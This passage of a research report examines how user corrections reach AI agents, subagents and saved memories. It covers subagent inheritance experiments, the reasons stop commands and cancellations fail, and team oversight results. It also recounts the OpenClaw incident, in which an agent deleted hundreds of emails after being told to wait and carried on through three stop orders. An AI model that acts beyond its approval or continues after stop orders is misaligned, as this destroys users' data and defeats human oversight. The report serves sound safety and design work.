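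Three Llama models showed a threshold instead of a band. On the counting task, the two smaller models did slightly worse with full inheritance at some levels of difficulty. The 8B model never did significantly worse on that task, but it lost 14 points on a version of the adding task that was hard for it. On MuSiQue and HotpotQA, no model did significantly worse by inheriting.

The order of the notes mattered too. In a smaller test with the 1.7B model, full inheritance lost 15 points when the outdated copies came last and gained 14 when they came first. A fork that starts just after the user's correction has the better order, but it could lose this advantage if the parent keeps repeating its old notes.

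To check that the effect didn't depend on notes written by the researchers, Hu and Ramachandran had a parent model write the notes. The parent drew a conclusion from part of the list, then received the rest and wrote a corrected note, and the subagent inherited both. The 1.7B model lost 17 points with one copy of the old note and 43 points with 32 copies, while the 4B and 8B models showed no significant harm. Only half of the 1.7B parents (30 cases) had reached the outdated conclusion and then corrected it, and in those cases the loss with 32 copies was 26 points. In a variant where the parent passed on only a brief note without its totals, no model did worse.

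These models are all smaller than those behind commercial office agents. Larger models may also be susceptible, since some that Menon and colleagues tested adopted the drift in a weaker agent's transcript.

### When the correct note is missing

In a further test, more relevant to corrections than the band, Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct note and left 32 copies of the outdated one next to the purchases. All four models tested then followed the outdated note in 69% to 97% of cases. The 8B model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%, although it could have added up the purchases itself. The stronger models had done well under full inheritance because they had a correct note to compare with the outdated one. Without it, they relied on the parent.

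A subagent that forked before the user's correction is in this position. It is worse off, because the purchases at least contained the right answer, whereas nothing on the shared drive shows what the user meant by "tidy".

The selected handoff did best, beating full inheritance by an average of 21 points on the main tasks, 10 on MuSiQue and 7 on HotpotQA. But the researchers knew which note was outdated, and a parent agent writing a brief may not. For example, the office agent could drop the 90-day rule and still tell a new subagent that the 2023 tenders are clutter.

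### Subagents that are already running

Claude Code normally runs subagents in the background while the user keeps talking to the parent agent. If the user tells the parent that "tidy" meant filing, the parent has to pass this on to the subagent. Anthropic's documentation says that a subagent treats messages from its parent as normal direction, including corrections mid-task. The user can also open a subagent's transcript and message the subagent directly. But if the subagent is waiting on an operation that Claude Code can't move to the background, it reads the message only when the operation ends, so a script that deletes 300 files might finish before the subagent reads the correction.

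Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026) point out in *When Child Inherits* that, in the programs they analysed, a correction the parent agent received after starting a subagent did not automatically reach that subagent. They propose a shared log of changes that each subagent checks before acting.

No published experiment seems to have tested whether a user's correction reaches subagents that are already running, or whether they follow it if it does. The experiments on single sessions and long runs give reason to doubt that they would follow it, since the finance subagent would already have an old brief and a record of its own deletions.

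A subagent can also pass the old interpretation back to its parent. The finance subagent might finish an hour after the user's correction and report that it has "removed 140 stale files as instructed". The parent would then have a message that treats deletion as the task and is more recent than the correction. Anthropic's program labels such reports as subagent output without the user's authority, which may help. The parent should still check each late report against the correction before acting on it.

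Finished subagents are also a risk, because Claude Code can resume one with its full history, and compacting the main conversation doesn't change that history. If the parent resumes the finance subagent in week five to "do the remaining folders", the parent's context may no longer mention the 90-day rule, but the subagent still has its original brief. Starting a new subagent with a new brief would avoid this.

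Subagents can also start their own subagents, by default down to three layers below the main conversation. A correction then has to pass through every agent in between, and any of them could shorten it to "be more careful with old files".

### Stopping subagents

While the user and the parent agent decide what to tell the subagents, the safest step is to stop the subagents. Stopping only the parent may not be enough, because it can leave orphaned subagents, which keep running after the agent that started them has stopped. Even in normal use, some Claude Code settings let a subagent outlast the subagent that started it, and it then reports to the main conversation.

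The closest test concerns single actions. For *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) examined six open-source agent frameworks in July. In all six, under some conditions, an action could still take effect after the program had reported the run as cancelled. An office user who sees "cancelled" should therefore check the drive's log before assuming that the deletions have stopped.

Cancelling one subagent can also leave other agents with plans that rely on its results. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use* (2026), a coordinating agent can cancel a subtask that is going wrong, but tasks that depend on it stay in the plan and go ahead without its result unless the coordinator changes them too. If the office agent had planned to buy less storage once the old files were gone, cancelling the deletions wouldn't by itself cancel the purchase.

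Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026), in *Airlock*, tested how to contain an error that other agents have already read. In their simulated smart-home service, a planning agent gave a faulty schedule to an assistant that controlled a lamp. When the alert came late, the assistant had already read the schedule, so blocking it at its source still let through 13 wrong lamp commands per run, as many as with no response. Stopping the whole team protected the lamp but shut down the assistant. Airlock records which agent has read what, so it could block every remaining wrong command while a separate automation agent kept working.

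This is a kind of dependency record, like those in a truth maintenance system, but it covers several agents. Deleting the 90-day rule from the parent's notes resembles blocking the schedule at its source, in that it comes too late for the subagents that have already read the rule. But the experiment tested technical faults that an alert had identified. After the user's complaint, someone would still have to work out that they should trace the 90-day rule.

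Some controls can limit the damage before anyone notices a mistake:

- The program can pass a stop signal down to every subagent, including those that other subagents started.
- The parent can give each subagent narrower permissions than its own. The finance subagent could have permission to move files but not to delete them.
- The program can require fresh authorisation for each serious step, so that permission granted in week one doesn't cover a deletion in week three.

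The system that Zhan and colleagues built includes versions of the last two. A subagent's permissions can't exceed its parent's, they expire, and the program checks them again just before a registered action takes effect. This check helps with a correction only if someone has changed the permissions. If the finance subagent is still allowed to delete files, its deletions will pass the check.

All these controls also depend on the firm running every agent involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Australian government and not an experiment, points out that an organisation loses this control when its agents work with those of other organisations. If the office agent had asked a storage company's agent to clear the archive, the firm could request a stop but might be unable to enforce it.

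### Who checks the whole team's work

After a correction, some agent has to check that the whole team is following it. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligning AI Teams* that teams often neglect this check. They asked a single agent, and a team of one manager and eight programmers, to build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose a balance between the two.

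All the agents ran on Claude models. The team's software caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, about 35 with Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 1 to 5 with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. On a second task, a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the teams did 3 to 17 points worse. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap there, so a model's result on one task did not reliably predict its result on the other.

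The transcripts suggest a reason for the gap between teams and single agents: on the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished software, notice that it missed patients, and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on that task, though the link was weaker for the recommender. Agents tended to stay within their own part of the job even when they saw a problem elsewhere. In the office, for example, the marketing subagent might notice that contracts had disappeared from the finance folders and carry on with marketing.

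Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. The table shows how much larger a share of the sepsis cases their software caught than an ordinary team's software did, after adjusting for the model.

| Arrangement | Gain over an ordinary team |
|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| Shared safety document | 15 points |
| One agent responsible for the safety of the whole system | 26 points |
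| Shared document and responsible agent | 32 points |
| A single agent instead of a team | 24 points |

The manager wrote the safety document before dividing up the work, and every programmer received it. On its own, the document helped some models more than others. It didn't lead agents to test more, but it seems to have made their individual decisions more cautious. The responsible agent had permission to change any part of the software, so one agent was accountable for problems between the parts. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help.

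### A shared statement that can change

A document like this might also carry corrections. The study didn't test that, since the manager wrote the document at the start and no user changed the task later. For the shared drive, the document might contain the user's original words, the current interpretation and a version number. When the user explains what "tidy" means, the parent would publish version 2, and every subagent would have to read it before moving or deleting anything else.

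Subagents might fail to look, so the program could refuse any deletion by a subagent whose brief came from version 1. It could then give that subagent the new statement, or stop it and start another. The correction would arrive even if the parent didn't pass it on, but the subagent might still not follow it.

The sepsis results suggest giving one agent the job of checking. In the office, that agent would review what the finance and marketing subagents did after receiving version 2, and it would need permission to stop them and restore files in any folder. It should work from the user's own message rather than the parent's summary, or it might enforce the parent's next misreading across the team.

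## Observations of deployed agents

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the task, the mistake and the moment of correction. Agents in everyday use make mistakes that nobody planned, but reports of these mistakes usually come from one person or one run, and the records needed to determine the cause are rarely public. These reports are most useful for finding kinds of failure that researchers didn't test for.

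### The OpenClaw inbox deletion

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. In February 2026, it deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend. The main evidence is Yue's own posts and a screenshot of the chat, which Willison (2026) reproduced and described on a weblog. According to these and later news reports, events went as follows:

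1. For weeks, Yue used the agent on a small "toy" inbox, and it worked well.
2. Yue asked it to check the real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act until told to.
3. The real inbox was so large that the program had to compact the session.
4. The agent began deleting emails. A comment in one of its commands describes a "nuclear option" of trashing everything older than 15 February that wasn't on a list of emails to keep.
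5. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what it was doing. Over the next three minutes, Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent continued.
6. Yue ran to the computer that hosted the agent and killed its processes. By then, it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.
7. When Yue asked what had happened, the agent admitted breaking the instruction. It said it had saved a hard rule to show a plan and get explicit approval before acting.

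Yue says the compaction lost the original instruction. This is plausible, since compaction led to similar deletions in Wang and colleagues' tests. But the summary that replaced Yue's conversation isn't public. CoClaw, a website about OpenClaw, points out that the public record doesn't establish Yue's exact setup or independently confirm that compaction was the cause.

Before the incident, Yue had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find in the agent's files, but she later wondered whether she had missed one. Such an instruction could also have encouraged the agent to act without approval, especially once the instruction to wait was gone.

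Two public databases list the incident, but neither adds independent evidence. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) cites a single news report, and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* is an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

Yue blamed the mistake partly on overconfidence after the weeks of success. If the compaction explanation is right, those weeks couldn't have revealed the problem, because the small inbox never filled the context window. OpenClaw's /compact command compacts a session on request. A user could send it during a trial on a small inbox and then check whether the agent still has its instruction to wait.

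### Why the stop messages failed

Losing the first instruction doesn't explain why the agent carried on after three new orders to stop. That failure probably has a different cause, which is visible in OpenClaw's code.

The program compares each incoming message with a list of stop commands and, if one matches, ends the run itself, without relying on the model to obey. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from around the time of the incident, shows what the list contained before the change: the command /stop and the words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt". A word counted only if it was the entire message, so the program treated "STOP OPENCLAW" as an ordinary chat message.

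In early 2026, OpenClaw by default held ordinary messages that arrived during a run and delivered them together when the run ended. If Yue used this default, the model may not have read any of the three orders while it was deleting emails. Yue's version and settings aren't public, so the model may instead have read the orders and ignored them. The incident therefore can't show whether the model would have obeyed an order to stop if it had read one.

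The code change added more stop phrases and made the program ignore punctuation at the end. The new list includes "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", so the incident probably prompted the change, although the code doesn't mention Yue. The developers first wrote a test to ensure that "do not do that" would not stop a run, but they soon reversed this decision. OpenClaw (2026) lists the phrase as a stop command in the notes for its 24 February test release.

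A longer list catches more phrasings, but not all of them. If a user of the shared drive wrote "stop deleting the tenders", the program would still treat it as an ordinary message. According to OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run*, the program now passes ordinary messages to the model during the run, just before the model chooses its next step. Users can also change a setting so that any new message aborts the run. By default, though, stopping the deletions still depends on the model reading the message and complying.

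Other products also distinguish commands from messages. Anthropic's *Commands Claude Tag understands* describes a workplace chat agent with a fixed command, !restart, for sessions that are stuck or have the wrong context. Anthropic warns that the program treats the message as an ordinary prompt if the user adds any other words to the command. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes a coding agent that lets users choose whether a message changes the current work or waits until that work is finished.

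In OpenClaw, /stop also clears queued follow-up messages and stops the subagents that the session started, and the reply states how many it stopped. The office user would need this kind of stop signal for the finance and marketing subagents. However, ending background processes that the agent has launched may require a separate command. If the office agent had started a long deletion script in the background, the user should check that the script has stopped too.

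A better stop command would have limited the damage to Yue's inbox, but the agent would still have started deleting. A saved rule might have prevented the deletion. Yue's original instruction was only in the chat. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* notes that MEMORY.md, the file where the agent saved its new rule, survives compaction. The model could still fail to follow a saved rule, and there is no public record of how the agent behaved afterwards. It is also unclear whether Yue recovered the emails.

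### A wrong landmark in Pokémon Red

Yue could see within minutes that something was wrong. An agent that works alone may instead explain away evidence that it is mistaken, as Claude did in the Pokémon Red test that Anthropic published in November 2026. 机器之心 describes the run in detail.

Claude had to cross Mount Moon, a cave with its entrance in the west and its exit in the east. A player who steps off a one-way ledge near the entrance lands back on the earlier route and can't climb up again. Claude used a nearby building, the Pokémon Center, as a landmark, but recorded it as east of the mountain when it was to the west.

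So when Claude left the building, it concluded that Mount Moon was behind it and recorded the crossing as finished. A few steps later, it fell off the ledge. The navigation tool didn't show the drop, so Claude decided that it had walked too far west from a position beyond the mountain. The fall could have shown that the note was wrong, but Claude explained the fall in a way that fit the note.

The office agent could do the same. If a colleague asked where a contract had gone, the agent might leave the 90-day rule unquestioned and conclude that people should open important files more often.

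Anthropic then corrected the note using dreaming, the offline review of an agent's logs. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026) reported that the company had launched dreaming as a product feature in May to help agents identify recurring mistakes and save useful memories.

With the corrected notes, Claude walked straight back to Mount Moon and eventually reached the next city, Cerulean. With the original notes, it fell back to the earlier route three times. After the third fall, it wrote that it would stop rather than keep going in circles, but it received an automatic reply to continue. It then retreated to the city before the mountain for supplies and had not reached Cerulean when the run ended.

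This is one illustrative comparison, so chance may have contributed to the difference. The engineers also chose a folder they knew contained an error. The case shows that dreaming can correct a false note, but not how often it finds unnoticed errors or changes accurate notes.

The transcripts also contained the information needed to find the error, but a review can't find every false lesson this way. In another run of the game, Claude Fable 5 failed to catch an easy creature with seven balls in a row. It then changed the rhythm of its button presses, caught the creature at once, and saved the new rhythm as advice for the next time several balls fail. The game decides catches partly at random, so the success may have been luck. But because the catch came right after the change, a review that checked the advice against the transcript would probably keep it.

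### Looking for the wrong kind of object

Claude plays Pokémon on a public livestream, where viewers can read the reasoning it writes. In late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 spent more than a week stuck in an office building called Silph Co. It needed an item that was lying on the floor. According to a viewer, Claude was convinced that it was looking for something else, so it walked past items without picking them up.

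An agent that is wrong about what to look for will have trouble correcting that belief by searching longer. Claude had another chance to find the item on each new floor, but it had already ruled out the things it needed to inspect. Similarly, an office agent that checked the drive for "mistakes in tidying" might look only for old files it had failed to delete.

Claude eventually finished the building, and by about 230,000 steps it had won all eight of the game's badges. Viewers had often called for the developers to step in, but Claude usually found a solution by chance if it kept trying. Letting an office agent keep trying is a poor way to correct it, since each further attempt on the shared drive might delete more files.

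Viewers can only infer what Claude believed from its text and moves. They also saw it fail to recognise objects plainly on the screen, so poor vision may have kept it from finding the item. They noticed that its progress depended heavily on its notes. Claude could repeat a difficult route competently with a good note, but one false assumption in a note could delay it for days.

Later models kept notes that were easier to check. In Anthropic's November experiments, the older Claude Sonnet 3.7 had written 413 files in 225 folders and won one badge after about 10,000 steps. It kept a separate file for each battle, item and character, and these files kept going out of date. During one stretch of 17 steps, it created six files and deleted nine without moving in the game. Fable 5 had nine files in two folders, plus an overview, and had won four badges. It left out anything the screen would show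 again and saved plans, strategies and rules it had tested. Opus 5.5 kept similar notes and finished the game.

Better notes can't be the only reason for the progress, because the newer models are also more capable in other ways. But a correction is easier to complete in nine files than in 413.

The newer models also recorded more about why they trusted a note. In a separate test, Claude answered a series of questions about a database, learned the right answer after each one, and could save a note for later. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 left unchecked guesses scattered over several files. Opus 4.7 began to mark which facts it had checked, and most of Opus 5's entries gave a rule and how the model knew it was right. These records provide part of the provenance a truth maintenance system needs.

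Telling the models exactly what to save could backfire. When Anthropic instructed Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of having a memory. After correcting an agent, it would probably be better to ask it to record the correction and the reason for it, without directing the rest of its note-taking.

### Whether reviewing transcripts helps in practice

Some developers have found less value in dreaming than Anthropic did. In *The bitter lesson for agent memory*, Kumar (2026) reports that agents which searched their own event logs got the best results on all the major memory benchmarks, and that adding dreaming did not improve these results with strong models. Kumar was writing for Hatchery, which has its own agent platform, so the comparison isn't independent.

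Even access to old transcripts may not help. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) reports that it didn't improve performance on software tasks when agents already had other sources of context. Automatically reviewing transcripts didn't help much either, unless a person took part. This is a practitioner's report from one company, but it goes against the author's interests, because the company had built a product around saved transcripts.

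These results don't necessarily contradict the Mount Moon case. They measure how well agents perform overall, and most tasks don't depend on a false note. A review could be worth running after a correction even if it doesn't improve performance on average.

The best time for the office agent's review would be just after the user's message in week three. The agent could then compare every note with the user's explanation of "tidy" and look for those that depended on deletion, such as the one about the nightly backup. Nobody seems to have published a test of dreaming for this purpose. Given theahura's experience, the user should check the proposed changes before the agent saves them.

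### SAMI's student records

SAMI is an agent that introduces online students at Georgia Tech to classmates they have something in common with. ChatGPT reads each student's introductory post and extracts details such as hobbies and location. SAMI stores these in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts, and uses them to find matches. Kim, Islam and Goel (2026) report in *A Metacognitive Architecture for Correcting LLM Errors in AI Agents* that more than 11,000 people used SAMI over ten semesters.

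Students often asked for changes to what SAMI had stored about them. Kim and colleagues sorted 32 reports in the project's issue tracker into eight types. They fixed four types with ordinary programming, including one in which SAMI matched students only because they were taking the same course. The other four arose when ChatGPT extracted details from a post or when a student's circumstances changed. The paper doesn't give the number of reports of each type, and the reports can't show how often SAMI made unreported mistakes.

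To handle these four types, the researchers added a second level to the program. The first level does SAMI's normal work. The second has a description of each task that the first performs, and uses it to trace a complaint to its source:

1. It extracts the details that the student wants to change.
2. It compares the complaint with the task descriptions and picks the most similar. If none is similar enough, it reports that it found no relevant task.
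3. It retrieves the student's stored details and original post, and ChatGPT decides what kind of change the student needs.
4. It looks up the repair procedure for that task and applies it to the stored details.
5. It explains to the student, step by step, what it changed and why.

In the paper's example, a student mentions Seoul, and SAMI wrongly stores it as the student's current home. After the student complains, the system traces the error to the extraction task, classifies it as a misinterpretation and changes the location to Atlanta.

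Kim and colleagues tested the design on 20 cases based on real student data, five of each type. They inserted an error where the type required one and wrote a short complaint, such as "I don't live in New York."

| What went wrong | Example | Correct diagnosis | Correct repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMI invented a detail | It stored "Atlanta", which the student never mentioned | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
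| SAMI missed a detail | It overlooked hiking as a hobby | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| SAMI misread a detail | It took a former home for the current one | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| The student's details changed | The student moved from Chicago to Seattle | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The system succeeded completely in 15 of the 20 cases. In three of the other five, it made the right repair despite a wrong diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis does no harm if the student only wants a different city in the record. It would matter on the shared drive, where the deleted files need to be restored after a misreading but not after a policy change.

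All the explanations received full marks, even when the diagnosis or repair was wrong. An accurate explanation of what the agent did therefore doesn't show that it did the right thing, so the user still has to check the result.

More detailed complaints helped. In a preliminary analysis, the system succeeded in all 20 cases with messages such as "It's Machine Learning for Trading, not just Machine Learning". It did worse when a student complained about two different kinds of detail at once. The office user should therefore probably say both what was wrong and what is right, and might do better to send unrelated corrections separately.

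Although SAMI has been in use for years, these results come from constructed cases, with only five of each type. The researchers planned to add the correction system to a course with more than 500 students in spring 2026. SAMI's task is also simpler than the office agent's, because each complaint concerns a fact about one person. The published procedure has no step for withdrawing introductions that SAMI had already made based on the wrong city.

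### Tools for inspecting and reverting memory

In SAMI, the program finds the record after the user complains. Many commercial products leave more of this search to people but give them tools for it. Besides the change log and saved versions described earlier, Anthropic's memory for Managed Agents has files that developers can export and edit. The developer console also shows memory updates as events within a session, so developers can see what the agent was doing when it saved a note.

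Developers can also redact content from a memory's history, or make a store read-only for some agents. A firm could keep its definition of "tidy" in a store that the office agent can read but not rewrite. Other products save the state of the session itself. For example, OpenClaw (2026) mentions a checkpoint history for sessions in its July release notes.

OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026) lets users correct an agent's work while the model is still responding, on supported connections to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This shortens the wait but doesn't guarantee that the agent will carry out the correction.

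The table shows how the main tools could help on the shared drive and what they would leave undone.

| Tool | How it could help | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|
| Viewing and editing memories | The user finds the 90-day rule and replaces it | Find the notes that depend on the rule |
| Log of changes | The user sees which session saved the rule | Work out what the agent inferred from it |
| Restoring an earlier version | The user brings back a note from before the mistake | Save again anything useful that the agent added later |
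| Redacting history | The user removes private details that the agent shouldn't have saved | Keep enough of the record to trace the deletions |
| Read-only store | The agent can't overwrite the firm's definition of "tidy" | Check that the agent follows the definition |
| Session checkpoint | The agent returns to an earlier point in the conversation | Repeat the correction, and restore files from a backup |

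Most of these tools work best if the user already suspects a particular note. They make it easier to inspect and undo a change, but none by itself identifies which of several hundred notes came from a misreading. Restoring old versions can make things worse. The 90-day rule dates from the first day, so a developer who went back only a week would restore a version that already contained it.

There is also little public evidence about how well people use these tools. Anthropic's examples come from customers such as Rakuten, which reports 97% fewer first-pass errors with agents that use the memory. This suggests the agents learned useful things, but it doesn't show whether anyone could find and remove a wrong lesson.

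Even a corrected note may not change what the agent does, because the program supplies it as context and doesn't enforce it. 机器之心 points out that, according to Anthropic's documentation, the model follows long instruction files less reliably. Adding a new rule after every mistake could make the agent less likely to follow the rules already in the file. A wrong note does more harm if the program loads it at the start of every session than if the agent has to look it up, which is a reason for developers to keep the part loaded automatically short.

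Permissions are safer than memory for enforcing rules that an agent must not break. Anthropic's guide to always-on agents lists permissions and memory as separate components. If Yue's email connection had required approval for each deletion, the agent couldn't have deleted anything without that approval, even after losing the instruction.

Timers are another separate component in the guide. They start scheduled work, so if the office agent had set one for a weekly "Friday deletion", editing its memory wouldn't cancel it. Unless the user also found and cancelled the timer, the agent would still receive an instruction to delete files every Friday.
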